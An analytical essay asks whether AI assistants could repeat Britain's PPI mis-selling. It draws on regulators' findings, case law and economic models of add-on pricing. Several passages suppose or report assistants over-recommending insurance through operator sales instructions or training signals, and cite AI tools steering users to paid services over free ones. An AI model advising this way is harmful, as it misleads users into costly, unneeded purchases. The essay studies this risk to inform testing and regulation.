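# Could AI assistants reproduce the mis-selling of payment protection insurance?

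## What PPI was and what the comparison with AI assistants asks

Borrowers take out payment protection insurance (PPI) alongside a loan, credit card or mortgage. It covers some or all of the repayments for a time if the borrower loses income through illness, accident or unemployment, and some policies also pay out on death. British lenders sold about 45 million policies between 1990 and 2010, many of them to people who did not need the cover or could not have claimed on it. The lenders later repaid customers more than £38 billion.

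AI assistants now answer questions that borrowers might once have asked a bank clerk, such as whether insurance on a loan is worth having. They could perhaps overstate the need for it, as the clerks did, and might do so even where nobody earns a commission on the answer.

The comparison concerns the way PPI was sold more than PPI itself, which has almost disappeared. According to the *Strategic review of markets remedies* (2026) by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), about 1% of adults held a policy in 2024, whereas about 12 million policies were in force in 2009. The CMA's *PPI Market Investigation Order 2011 (as varied in 2018)* had banned lenders from selling PPI during the credit sale. The CMA revoked that order on 4 November 2026, the same day as a similar one on extended warranties for electrical goods (CMA, 2026). Retailers still sell other extras at the checkout. In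 June 2026 the CMA fined an electrical retailer £720,000 over charges that it had automatically opted customers into during online purchases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority fined Marks Electrical GBP 720,000*.

### What the borrower paid for

PPI was an add-on, a secondary product that a seller offers while the customer is buying something else. Most sales took place face to face or by telephone, either with the lender or with a go-between such as a loan broker or car showroom. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. According to its *Redress for payment protection insurance (PPI) mis-sales* (2014), around 48% of all policies were single-premium policies on unsecured loans, around 36% were credit card policies, and around 15% were regular-premium policies on loans or mortgages.

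How borrowers paid for PPI mattered a good deal. With a regular premium, the borrower paid monthly, and on a credit card the monthly charge was a percentage of the outstanding balance. With a single premium, the lender charged the full price of the cover at the start and usually added it to the loan, so the borrower paid interest on the insurance as well as on the money borrowed.

In an illustrative case, a borrower wants £5,000 over five years at 10% nominal annual interest and accepts a policy with a single premium of £1,000. The monthly payment on a sum P is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−60), where r is the monthly interest rate, here 0.10/12. That comes to about £21.25 for every £1,000 borrowed.

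| | Loan alone | Loan with PPI | Cost of the PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | £5,000 | £6,000 | £1,000 |
| Monthly payment (rounded) | £106.24 | £127.48 | £21.25 |
| Total over 60 months | £6,374 | £7,649 | £1,275 |

The usual measure of what customers get back is the claims ratio, the share of premiums that the insurer pays out as claims. *Developments in PPI markets since the 2009 report*, from the Competition Commission, the CMA's predecessor, defines it as claims paid plus any change in the money set aside for claims, divided by premiums earned, all net of reinsurance. At an assumed ratio of 15%, customers who each pay a £1,000 premium get back £150 on average. That is about 12p for every pound of the £1,275 that leaves the borrower's account.

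A low claims ratio does not by itself make a purchase foolish. Insurance in general has to pay out less than it takes in, and people reasonably pay something to avoid a loss they could not bear. But £1,275 is a steep price for an average return of £150, and even a borrower who does claim may lose money. If the policy meets the full monthly payment of £127.48, it takes ten months of benefit to recover the cost, so a policy that stopped paying after nine months could never recover it. In *The assessment and redress of Payment Protection Insurance complaints* (2010), the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), listed common sales failings, including the sale of policies whose total cost, with interest, exceeded the benefits payable (life cover aside).

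Early repayment made a single premium even more expensive. If the borrower in the example settled the loan after two years, they would have paid about £510 towards the insurance and would still owe about £658 of it. Two years of cover would then have cost £1,168, less any refund, whereas a borrower on a regular premium could have stopped paying at that point. The FSA found that firms commonly failed to warn single-premium customers that the refund would not be proportionate to the unused term.

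Part of the premium went to the seller as commission for making the sale, so it never reached the insurer's claims fund. A lender that sold single-premium PPI therefore earned both commission and interest from the policy. In the example, the interest alone is £275.

### When a sale is a mis-sale

Mis-selling means selling a product through misleading or unbalanced information, or without the checks on suitability or eligibility that the seller owed the customer. It depends on how the sale was conducted, so a borrower whose policy later paid out may still have grounds for complaint. Never having claimed is not in itself grounds for complaint, since most people with insurance never claim. The FCA accepts that payment protection can meet a need for some borrowers, and an AI system that advised everybody against it would fail those people. A fair test therefore has to count both over-recommendation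 (advising people to buy more often, or more firmly, than their need justifies) and its opposite, under-recommendation.

The FSA's list of failings illustrates how firms mis-sold PPI. Some firms included the insurance in the loan quotation without asking the customer. Some led customers to believe they had to take it to get the loan, or that it would improve their chances. Advisers recommended policies without checking whether the customer had a medical condition that the policy excluded, or already had savings, employer sick pay or other insurance that would serve the same purpose.

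One item on the list concerns the difference between advised sales, in which the seller makes a personal recommendation, and non-advised sales, in which the seller only supplies information. The FSA counted it as a failing when a firm that claimed to be selling without advice gave an opinion on the merits of buying. People who ask a chatbot whether they should take the insurance are asking for that kind of opinion, and they usually get one.

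### Five conditions

Low value alone would not have produced the PPI affair, and neither would high commissions. Five conditions held together:

1. The product is poor value, or unusable, for many of the people who buy it.
2. The seller offers it while they are deciding something else.
3. Someone profits from the sale.
4. The seller overstates the need for it, or leaves the buyer's eligibility unchecked.
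5. Buyers learn of the mistake late or never.

Many decent products meet one or two of these conditions. A phone case sold at the till meets the second and third, and few people object. Later sections test how far each condition applies to AI assistants, but first we need to explain what would count as applying.

The timing of the offer gave lenders what competition economists call a point-of-sale advantage, which shielded them from competition at the moment of the main purchase. The Competition Commission's *PPI — Final Report* (2009) concluded that businesses offering PPI alongside credit faced little or no competition for their own credit customers. An AI system could well help here, because a borrower with a phone can get a second opinion during the sale, which earlier borrowers could not. The consumer association Which? (2026), responding to an FCA review of AI in retail finance, expects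 that well-designed tools could make searching easier and help people avoid decisions driven by impulse or fear. Whether this weakens the seller's advantage depends on whose assistant the borrower consults, and an assistant built into the lender's own application form might strengthen it.

The profit condition needs more care with AI assistants, because the adviser and the firm that gains from the sale can be separate. With PPI they were usually the same firm or linked by commission. If a chatbot that earns nothing from the sale persuades a shopper to buy a warranty, the retailer still profits, so the condition holds in a weak sense, but the profit did not cause the advice. Which? similarly distinguishes a tool whose objectives differ from the customer's and which promotes expensive products to earn commission from a tool that gives bad recommendations because it is of inadequate quality.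 It adds that many people may feel uncomfortable challenging the answer, whatever the cause of the error. The two cases may look identical to the customer, but they need different remedies, since a ban on commission would not improve a poor-quality tool.

Buyers may be late to discover that an insurance policy is unsuitable, because most never make a claim. A self-employed borrower whose policy excluded the self-employed might find out only after losing work, or might repay the loan on time and never know.

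### Four kinds of assistant

"Assistant" here means a conversational AI system that answers users' questions about purchases or makes purchases for them. There are four kinds, which differ in who runs them, who gains from a sale and which rules apply.

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about everything, including add-ons. In the simplest case, the developer gains nothing when a user buys insurance, though advertising or fees from merchants would change that. These chatbots also fall outside the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary around activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation. Not all users realise this. City AM's *Use AI for investing at your own risk, warns watchdog* reports that nearly a third of those asked thought they could get compensation from the official schemes if AI advice went wrong. The boundary may move. *FCA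 weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the FCA was considering a review of it in September 2026, and Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* lists these three chatbots among the tools that might come under the FCA's oversight.

A financial firm's own assistant is the kind most like the clerk who sold PPI. The bank or insurer that runs it profits from the sale and answers to the FCA for what customers are told. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice for such firms, drawn partly from its supervision and partly from schemes in which firms test AI with its oversight.

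A retailer's AI shopping assistant helps a customer choose a washing machine and may offer a protection plan with it. It is comparable to a shop assistant who has a target for selling warranties. The sums are smaller than with PPI, but the offer comes at the same awkward moment, during another transaction.

The agent that buys for the user acts most independently, because it can complete a purchase without the user seeing each step. If the checkout page offers insurance, the agent accepts or declines it. The user may never have considered the add-on, which changes the meaning of "while they are deciding something else" and makes late discovery more likely. Which? argues for keeping some "positive friction", pauses in which a customer can reconsider. It also warns that an agent standing between buyer and seller could break the legal chain that some credit-card protections depend on. *FCA says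 consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA has said such agents need clear limits.

### How training and instructions shape the advice

The same underlying model can serve as all four kinds, and its advice depends on both its training and the instructions it is given. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which will include insurers' sales copy and consumer journalists' warnings about add-ons. The developer then trains it further using a training signal, meaning whatever scores its answers. In the common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. The operator, the firm that deploys the assistant, then gives it standing instructions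 that users do not normally see. These might set a polite tone or require the assistant to mention the protection plan whenever someone buys a television.

Each stage could lead an assistant to over-recommend cover, and only some of the ways this could happen involve a commission. An operator that profits from sales can instruct the assistant to recommend cover, or use sales results as the training signal. Raters judge an answer within minutes of reading it, long before anyone could know whether the policy would have paid out. If they like advice that sounds careful and protective, training on their ratings could push a model towards recommending cover even when nobody pays a commission on it. If they like scepticism about extras, training could equally push the model the other way. The training method alone doesn't determine which will happen, so the question needs to be tested by experiment.

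### Can, do, and at what scale

Warnings that AI will bring "another PPI" tend to run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

The claim that assistants *can* over-recommend is the easiest to establish. It takes only one experiment in which an assistant recommends unneeded cover after being instructed to sell or trained with rewards for sales. Such an experiment would not show how often this happens outside the laboratory.

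Showing that AI assistants *do* reproduce this mis-selling, and not only that they could, requires putting realistic questions to the assistants in the form people actually use, and judging the answers against an independent standard of who needs the product. Which? found that some AI tools, when advising on tax refunds, put paid-for services ahead of the tax authority's free ones. This resembles over-recommendation, although Which?'s account gives no sign that anyone paid for the recommendations, and a single bad answer doesn't show how often this happens.

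The claim that AI assistants could match *PPI's scale* is the hardest to establish. The total harm is roughly the number of people who ask, multiplied by the share wrongly told to buy, the share of those who follow the advice and would not have bought anyway, and the loss on each purchase. PPI sales averaged more than two million a year for two decades, and a single premium could cost over a thousand pounds. An assistant that oversold £40 warranties would need a vast audience, such as the largest chatbots have, to do as much harm.

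The argument about scale also depends on speed. The headline of City AM's *AI could trigger a PPI level scandal in 'two weeks'* comes from an unnamed compliance chief at a wealth manager, quoted in a report by Zango, a regulatory compliance company. The report draws on interviews with 27 senior finance executives and on industry roundtables, so it is evidence of what people in the industry fear, and Zango has a commercial interest in that fear. Rapid spread is still plausible, because a bank had to train thousands of staff to mis-sell PPI, whereas one change to a model or its instructions alters every conversation at once. The two-week figure is a guess about how fast bad advice could spread, not about how many people would act on it.

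## The case record of how PPI was sold

British borrowers paid about £44 billion in premiums for their 45 million PPI policies. Sales grew quickly through the 1990s and peaked in 2004, according to the FCA. About two thirds of sales came before January 2005, when the FSA took over the regulation of insurance selling. Until then, sellers were subject to a voluntary industry code and the general law. Most of the premiums were from 2001 or later, with £16.9 billion for 2001 to 2004 and about £17 billion for the years after that, according to FSA figures reposted by Mondo Visione, a financial news site.

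The familiar total of 45 million policies is probably too low. The Competition Commission collected yearly figures from the twelve largest lenders and a handful of catalogue retailers, which together sold 8.3 million policies in 2003 and 7.1 million in 2004. (Premiums still peaked in 2004, at just under £4 billion.) If 30 million policies date from before 2005, those two years account for half of them, leaving little more than a million a year for the previous thirteen years. Yet *Protection racket*, a report by the charity Citizens Advice, cites industry estimates of 6.5 to 7.5 million new policies a year. Thomas (2016), in *Impact of PPI mis-selling*, a review of how the Financial Ombudsman Service handled PPI disputes, says the total may be as high as 60 million.

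PPI take-up varied widely by type of borrowing. In 2003, 58% of new personal loans from the large lenders came with PPI, as did 39% of new credit cards. The figure was 83% for second-charge mortgages, which are loans secured on a home that already has a mortgage, and 20% for ordinary first mortgages. People with a first mortgage usually owe far more than people with a personal loan, and they can lose their home, so one might expect them to want the cover more. Differences in need may explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

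Policies on second-charge mortgages were also the most expensive. Their average premium was roughly £1,750 in 2003 and £4,300 in 2006, estimated by dividing each year's total premiums by the number of new policies.

### Prices and profits

The Competition Commission concluded in 2009 that the leading sellers had charged persistently high prices because they faced little competition. The clearest evidence of poor value is the claims ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. MoneySavingExpert, a consumer finance website, lists the averages the Commission published in 2008: 78% for car insurance and 54% for home insurance, against 28% for mortgage PPI, 15% for personal loan PPI and 11% for credit card PPI. An earlier Office of Fair Trading inquiry found a similar gap, with 19% for PPI and 74% for motor insurance, according to the trade publication NS Insurance.

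The table shows those ratios alongside the Competition Commission's take-up figures and the FCA's uphold rates (the share of complaints decided in the customer's favour).

| Type of borrowing | Take-up of PPI, 2003 | Claims ratio published in 2008 | Uphold rate at large firms, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loan | 58% | 15% | about 85% (single premium) |
| Credit card | 39% | 11% | over 60% |
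| First mortgage | 20% | 28% | about 50% (regular premium) |

Mortgage PPI returned the most to customers, and lenders sold it least often and with the fewest justified complaints. But card PPI had the lowest claims ratio of the three types, yet firms upheld fewer complaints about it than about single-premium loan policies. Poor value and bad selling generally went together, but they are different faults, and a test of AI advice would need to measure them separately.

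PPI claims rose with unemployment in the recession of 2009. The Competition Commission's *Payment protection insurance market investigation* (2010) found that even then, every kind of PPI except mortgage PPI had a lower claims ratio than motor, property, or accident and health insurance had had in 2006. This weakens one possible defence of the low ratios, which is that insurers collect premiums in good years to pay claims in bad ones.

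The sellers kept most of what the insurers did not pay out. Retail Banker International, a trade magazine, quotes the Commission's estimate that in 2006 the twelve largest sellers earned £1.4 billion more than their cost of capital, on premiums of £3.5 billion. It also quotes a return on equity of 490%, but the Commission assumed that selling PPI tied up capital equal to only 12% of the income from it, and with so little capital almost any healthy margin would produce a very high return. The excess profit as a share of premiums is a better guide, and it was still high at 40%.

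The Competition Commission's *PPI PROVISIONAL FINDINGS* (2008) reported evidence that some lenders used high PPI prices to subsidise the interest rates on their personal loans. At those lenders, borrowers who refused the insurance got cheaper loans, paid for by those who accepted it.

### Why borrowers did not shop around

According to the Commission, lenders had a point-of-sale advantage partly because borrowers concentrated on the loan and its interest rate, then made what the inquiry's chairman called a "snap decision" when the lender brought up the insurance. Many did not know that other firms sold PPI. Those who tried to compare policies found that terms and pricing structures differed, and often could not get an accurate price without going through much of a loan application. A single premium made it expensive to switch later. Lenders made little effort to win each other's PPI customers,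 and each held what the Commission called an "effective monopoly" over its own borrowers.

The Commission had no provisional complaint against the insurers that underwrote the policies. Market power lay with whichever firm was talking to the borrower when insurance came up. This may be the inquiry's most useful finding for AI assistants, since an assistant that people consult before every purchase would be in much the same position.

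In a survey for the Commission, however, 50% to 60% of customers, depending on the product, said it would be less convenient to buy the loan and the insurance separately, while 30% to 36% preferred a gap. Personal loan customers valued buying both together at £7 to £9 a month, compared with an average premium of £30.50. Barclays challenged the Commission's conclusions before the Competition Appeal Tribunal in 2009. The tribunal agreed that the Commission had not taken this convenience into account when it decided on a sales ban, but did not overturn its finding that competition did not work.

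### What sellers said and left out

A firm can overcharge without misleading anybody. The evidence that sellers also misled people comes mainly from the FSA's list of fifteen common failings, which it compiled from its reviews of firms, mystery shopping and enforcement cases.

Several of the failings concern whether the customer chose the insurance at all. Some firms implied that it was compulsory or would help a loan application, pressured customers into taking it, or completed the sale without their explicit agreement. Others did not make clear that the policy was optional, or even that it was insurance. The FSA's list doesn't use the phrase "pre-ticked boxes", which often appears in popular accounts, but automatically adding the cover to a quotation has the same effect.

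Two surveys used by the Commission found that customers believed PPI helped an application, and the Commission judged in 2010 that they still believed it. Customers could believe this without anyone telling them, so a seller could benefit from the misunderstanding by keeping quiet. This matters for testing assistants because an answer can contain no false statement and still leave the user's most expensive mistake uncorrected.

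Firms also failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that customers could claim on the policies they bought, and some knew, or should have known, that part of the cover did not apply to the customer. The Independent reported in 2008 that many policyholders could not claim because they were self-employed or had a medical condition. Pinsent Masons' *Regulator attacks payment protection insurance sales*, from the same year, cites an estimate by Which? that up to two million loan customers might hold policies they could never have claimed on. Which? was campaigning on the issue at the time, so the number is best treated as a rough upper figure.

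Sellers also obscured the cost. Some quoted only the monthly price, or did not separate it from the loan repayment. When selling single-premium policies, some did not mention the interest on the premium, or that the cover would end before the loan did. PPI could add a large sum to the debt. The Independent gave an example in which it added £3,000 to a £7,500 loan.

The FSA was especially strict about sales conversations. A salesperson who described the benefits aloud had to give a balanced account aloud, and could not leave the exclusions in a document for the customer to read later. A chatbot that praises a protection plan in its reply and puts the exclusions behind a link would fail the same test.

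Banks objected strongly to the list, arguing that the FSA was applying new, higher standards to old sales. The FSA replied that it had identified similar practices in its published reviews of 2005, 2006 and 2007, and in April 2011 the High Court rejected the industry's challenge. The list gives the types of failing but not how often each occurred.

### Scripts and sales targets

The enforcement notices are more specific because each deals with one firm. By August 2010 the FSA had brought 24 cases over PPI selling, and the final count was 28 firms and seven individuals.

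Alliance & Leicester received the largest of these fines, £7 million, in October 2008. According to the FSA's final notice, over three years the bank had sold about 210,000 policies by telephone alongside personal loans, at an average price of £1,265. Its advisers included the insurance in quotations without making clear that it was optional. The bank had also trained them to pressure customers who asked why it was included. That training is the closest parallel in the PPI record to the standing instructions an operator gives an AI assistant. Advisers who thought this was wrong could at least depart from the script, and presumably some did.

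Two months later the FSA fined Egg, an internet bank, £721,000 over telephone sales of credit card PPI. According to the FSA's notice, staff used inappropriate techniques to persuade customers who had already said they did not want the insurance.

The clearest evidence on staff pay comes from a slightly later case about other products. In 2013 the FCA fined Lloyds Banking Group £28 million for poor control of its incentive schemes for selling investments and protection products. Advisers who missed their targets risked demotion, which in the FCA's worked example nearly halved a mid-level basic salary. One adviser, facing demotion, sold policies to himself, his wife and a colleague. These sales took place between 2010 and 2012, after the PPI boom, so they are only indirect evidence about PPI, but they show how targets can lead to sales that neither customers' needs nor misleading claims explain.

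Fines did little to change how firms sold PPI. The trade magazine Life Insurance International reports fines of £610,000 for GE Capital Bank in 2007 and £1.085 million for HFC Bank in 2008. The fines in the first 24 cases totalled £12.6 million, less than 1% of what the twelve largest sellers earned above their cost of capital in 2006 alone. The FCA later accepted that the profits were too large for its predecessor's warnings and fines to change firms' behaviour.

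### Plevin and the undisclosed commission

Most of these failings involve something the seller said or should have asked. In *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance* (November 2014), the UK Supreme Court extended the idea of unfairness to something the customer had no way of knowing.

Susan Plevin, a college lecturer, borrowed £34,000 from Paragon through a broker in 2006, to repay over ten years. The loan came with five years of PPI at a single premium of £5,780, which Paragon added to the debt. The money divided as follows:

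| Recipient | Amount | Share of premium |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | £1,870 | 32.4% |
| Paragon | £2,280 | 39.4% |
| Insurer | £1,630 | 28.2% |

Commission made up 71.8% of the premium. Nobody told Plevin how much it was or that the lender was getting a share, and the FSA's rules did not require anyone to disclose either fact.

The case turned on section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets a court intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. In 2011 the Court of Appeal had ruled that a lender who broke no regulatory rule by not disclosing commission had not made the relationship unfair, even though the commission in that case was 87%. The Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Sumption accepted that borrowers could expect intermediaries to earn some commission, and that there was no exact point at which failing to disclose it became unfair, but he found this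 commission well beyond that point. He said a reasonable person who learned that more than two thirds of the premium was going to intermediaries would have questioned whether the policy was worth buying.

The court found unfairness in the commission and the failure to disclose it. It did not hold Paragon responsible for the broker's failure to assess Plevin's needs properly, because the broker was not acting on Paragon's behalf when it assessed them. After the judgment, a lender could lose a case over undisclosed commission even if its staff had followed every rule and described the policy accurately.

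The commission on Plevin's policy was high but not extreme. In the Competition Commission's data, the largest sellers took in about £2.6 billion a year from PPI between 2003 and 2005 in commission and shares of profit, or about two thirds of the roughly £3.9 billion in premiums.

The reasoning in *Plevin* requires a lender, a borrower and a concealed payment, which limits how far it applies to AI assistants. If a general-purpose chatbot recommends a bad policy but earns nothing from it, there is no commission to conceal, so *Plevin*'s main addition to the law would not help the user.

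### Australia, the United States and the European Union

Regulators on three continents have described much the same pattern of mis-selling. This suggests that it did not stem only from British banking habits, so the case may be relevant to what AI assistants might do in other countries.

In Australia the product is called consumer credit insurance. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) told banks how to improve their selling in 2011. It examined eleven lenders for a July 2019 report and found that customers got back 19 cents in claims for every dollar of premium, and only 11 cents where the insurance came with a credit card, the same ratio as in Britain. Lenders had sold policies to people who could not claim on them and had used high-pressure tactics by phone. ASIC secured repayments of more than A$100 million and banned unsolicited phone sales of the insurance from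 January 2020. Since October 2021, Australian law has also required a four-day pause between the main purchase and the sale of most add-on insurance.

American card issuers sold a product similar to PPI, called payment protection or debt cancellation, in which the bank itself agrees to suspend or cancel the debt. The US Government Accountability Office calculated in 2011 that cardholders received 21 cents in benefits for every dollar in fees. The following year the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) brought its first enforcement action, against Capital One, over these add-ons. It found that the bank's call-centre contractors had misled customers about the cost of the products and whether they were optional, and had enrolled some people who were ineligible for the benefits because they had no job. Capital One agreed to refund about $140 million to two million customers and to pay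 the CFPB a $25 million penalty. By 2015 the CFPB had brought similar cases against Discover, Bank of America and Citibank. In Discover's case it objected both to the telephone scripts and to staff who spoke faster when they reached the compulsory disclosures.

In 2022, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision in the EU, reviewed credit protection sold through banks. It found high commissions, low claims and borrowers with little real choice of insurer. EIOPA formally warned insurers and banks to make sure the products offered fair value, and said national supervisors would act if they did not. This response was milder than Britain's or Australia's, partly because national authorities hold most of the powers over individual firms.

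The foreign cases show that the pattern can recur under different laws and product names, so Britain was probably not an exception. They are weaker as independent confirmation than they might appear, because later regulators knew about PPI and went looking for something like it. They also don't show how often the pattern recurs, since people rarely write long reports about markets where banks sell credit insurance fairly.

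### Who is missing from the record

Complaints are an uncertain guide to how many British PPI policies were mis-sold. By mid-2014 firms had received over 13 million complaints and upheld about 70% of them, or roughly nine million. If each upheld complaint concerned a different policy, they covered a fifth of the 45 million policies sold. But people who complain are not a random sample of customers, and advertising by claims companies prompted a great many of them to complain. In 2011 the large firms also paid most complainants without examining the merits, to clear the backlog. On the other hand, many customers with good grounds never complained, and some had forgotten they had the insurance or never knew. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody can say with confidence which is larger.

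Enforcement files have a different bias, since regulators choose the worst firms, or at any rate the ones where they expect to win.

The reported success rate of PPI claims depends greatly on the sample. The insurance industry said that insurers approved around 85% of claims, but a 2001 survey of people who had come to Citizens Advice about their debts found that 85% of those who had claimed on PPI had been unsuccessful. Both figures may well be correct, because people whose insurance pays out have less reason to visit a debt adviser, and the industry's rate leaves out anyone who was put off claiming.

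Some buyers did need the cover. In 2009 the legal news service Out-Law quoted the Association of British Insurers, which protested that unemployment claims on PPI had risen 69% in twelve months, just as the Competition Commission was proposing to restrict sales. The insurers had an interest in making that argument, but the unemployment claims were real. People also sought out cover themselves as the economy worsened. Sales of the Post Office's stand-alone income protection policy rose sharply between September 2008 and January 2009, and so many buyers claimed that the Post Office had to raise its prices that April. An adviser who told everyone in autumn 2008 to refuse payment protection would have harmed some of them badly.

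The hardest gap to fill in the British record is how much of the overselling would have remained if nobody had earned anything from it. Commission and profit shares were standard among the large lenders, so the record contains no comparable group of sellers who offered PPI at the same moment, to the same sort of borrower, with nothing to gain.

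## Economic models of selling unneeded cover

The PPI record has no comparison group of sellers without commission, but economists can remove commission from a model and work out what changes. This requires a definition of unneeded cover, and insurance theory has a fairly exact one.

### When cover is worth its price

The most a buyer should pay for insurance is the premium at which they would be equally well off with or without the policy. If the possible loss is small compared with the buyer's wealth, that maximum is roughly

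pL + ½ × A × p(1 − p)L²

where p is the chance of the loss, L is its size and A is the buyer's aversion to risk. The first part, pL, is the expected loss, or what the risk costs on average. The rest is a risk premium, the extra that a cautious buyer will pay for certainty. Economists usually state aversion to risk relative to wealth (A multiplied by wealth), and they mostly put this relative risk aversion in single figures.

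An £80 extended warranty might cover an appliance with a 10% chance of needing a £150 repair. If the buyer has wealth of £20,000 and a relative risk aversion of 3, their absolute risk aversion, A, is 0.00015. The expected loss is £15 and the risk premium is 15p, so the warranty is worth at most about £15.15 to the buyer.

Changing the assumptions about the buyer does little to justify the £80 price. A relative risk aversion of 10 raises the maximum to £15.51, and only a figure above 600 would justify £80. Even somebody with only £300, who would lose half of it to the repair, should pay no more than about £37 (calculated exactly, because the formula is less accurate when the loss is a large share of wealth). A much less reliable appliance, with a better than even chance of breaking down, would justify the price. For small losses, an assistant can therefore give sound advice using little more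 than the failure rate and the cost of repair.

By contrast, cover against losing an income can be worth far more than the expected loss. Suppose a household has £100,000, mostly in its home, and a 2% chance that unemployment will lead to repossession and cost it £80,000. The expected loss is £1,600. With the same relative risk aversion of 3, full cover is worth up to about £17,800, or eleven times the expected loss.

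That value depends on the policy paying out. Two borrowers offered the same PPI policy at the same price could need opposite advice if its exclusions apply to only one of them. An assistant that did not ask about their circumstances would give one of them the wrong advice.

### Why competition can leave add-on prices high

If a warranty worth £15 sells for £80, a rival shop should be able to win customers by charging £30. One traditional explanation for why this doesn't happen is that shops compete on the price of the appliance instead, so customers save on the appliance what they overpay for the warranty. In *A Model of Add-on Pricing* (2005), Glenn Ellison worked out when this is true.

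In Ellison's model, two shops each sell a main product and an add-on whose price customers learn only on arrival. Going elsewhere then takes effort, so each shop charges as much for the add-on as its customers will pay. If customers are much alike, they all buy the add-on, and competition lowers the main product's price to offset the add-on's. But if some customers look for bargains and refuse extras, while others care less about price and accept them, a shop that cuts its advertised price attracts mostly bargain hunters, who are the least profitable customers. Both shops therefore have less reason to cut prices, and both make more money.

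This argument has a gap, which Ellison acknowledged. If advertising is free, a shop could advertise a slightly cheaper add-on and take the other shop's best customers. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explained why it might not in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. Their model adds customers who do not think about the add-on when they choose a seller.

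In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a Hilton room costs $100 to provide. The hotel charges $80 for it and makes another $20 from extras such as parking and telephone calls, which cost it nothing. Suppose a rival chain called Transparent charges $100 with free extras, and warns the public about Hilton's charges. A guest who heeds the warning can still stay at Hilton and avoid the extras, at an inconvenience worth $10. The total of $90 is still less than Transparent's $100. The warning would lose Hilton money and win Transparent no customers, so neither has a reason to issue it. They called this the "curse of debiasing".

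In their model, hidden prices can survive competition if the share of unaware customers is greater than e/p̄, where e is the cost of avoiding the add-on and p̄ is the highest price the seller can charge for it. In the hotel example, this threshold is $10/$20, or half. AI assistants could reduce the share of unaware customers by warning people, but they may also lower the threshold by making add-ons easier to avoid. If avoidance cost $1 instead of $10, hidden prices could survive with just over 5% of customers unaware. Assistants could therefore protect their own users without ending hidden pricing.

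Gabaix and Laibson's model fits the lenders that used PPI profits to subsidise loan rates, but it describes the welfare losses less well. It treats the add-on as useful, so the waste is the effort people make to avoid it, whereas buying a policy that the borrower could never claim on is itself wasteful.

In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) tested a related worry, that sellers will recover lost fees from people who have no assistant. They simulated a car-rental market in which language models played 200 renters and six sellers. The contract included a pre-ticked add-on of up to $12, which an assistant could cancel online. Assistants with authority to cancel saved their users $13.7 per day of rental while sellers' terms stayed fixed, and $8.7 after sellers adapted. A simpler model, in which renters and sellers followed fixed rules, had forecast that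 people without assistants would pay $3.6 a day more. In the simulation, sellers raised the daily rate but cut the fees for everybody, so people without assistants paid about $0.4 more, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

This is encouraging, but the simulated renters were unlike real customers. They read contract terms on 82.5% of days, whereas Huang and Xiao cite field data in which at most 1% of shoppers did so. The simulated renters' weakness was failing to act. Without help, they cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. Real customers who never notice the charge might be easier to exploit.

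### Paying one person to find customers and advise them

*Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) addresses why sellers tell people that they need a product, which hidden prices do not explain. It models a firm that sells through an agent, here a salesperson or broker, who must put effort into finding customers and then advise them on whether the product suits them. The firm cannot observe the agent's effort or the customer's needs. It knows only whether a sale took place and, sometimes, that a customer complained afterwards.

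When an agent makes no sale, the firm cannot tell whether the agent was idle or found a customer and correctly told them not to buy. If the firm pays only for sales, the agent loses money by being honest. To prevent this, the firm must also pay a salary when there is no sale, and withhold all pay when it discovers an unsuitable sale.

In the simplest version of the model, the commission has to be c/(mq), where c is the agent's cost of effort, m is the chance of reaching a customer and q is the share of customers the product suits. The salary has to be the commission multiplied by (1 − d)/d, where d is the chance that the firm discovers an unsuitable sale. The table assumes that each attempt costs the agent £10 in effort, half of attempts reach a customer, and the product suits 40% of customers.

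| What the firm does | Commission per sale | Salary per attempt | Average pay per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires honest advice, discovers 80% of unsuitable sales | £50 | £12.50 | £22.50 |
| Requires honest advice, discovers 20% of unsuitable sales | £50 | £200 | £210 |
| Lets the agent sell to anyone | £20 | none | £10 |

Honest advice becomes very expensive to provide when mistakes are unlikely to be discovered, as was the case with PPI for years.

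In the full model, the agent has only an imperfect impression of each customer, and the firm decides how strict the agent should be. Strictness reduces expected penalties, but it gives up the profit from extra sales and requires the firm to pay the agent more. The firm therefore tolerates some sales on which it expects to lose money, because preventing them would cost even more in pay. It is stricter when penalties are higher, detection is better, or it tells customers how it pays the agent, and laxer when customers are harder to find. Competition can make firms stricter or laxer, since lower prices make a bad sale less tempting, but new rivals can make customers scarcer and so push firms towards steeper commissions.

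Inderst and Ottaviani also found that an industry left to set its own penalties would set them too low. This is because a firm counts the agent's extra pay as a cost, although for society it is only a transfer from the firm to the agent.

Part of this theory fits PPI poorly. The model predicts higher standards when advisers don't have to search for customers, and bank staff hardly had to, because borrowers had already come in for a loan. Large profits and small penalties are therefore the more likely explanation for the banks' conduct. The search for customers may matter more for loan brokers, such as the one in the *Plevin* case.

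### When the buyer cannot check the advice

A garage that diagnoses a fault also sells the repair, and the customer may never know whether the car needed it. Economists call such products credence goods. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) count financial advisers among the experts who supply them.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out a model that covers most of the earlier theory. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one. An expensive treatment solves both, and a cheap one solves only the minor problem. In car repair, for example, a customer who gets too little treatment finds out because the car still doesn't work, but one who gets too much has a working car and is satisfied.

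Advice about insurance has much the same structure:

| | Customer needs the cover | Customer does not need it |
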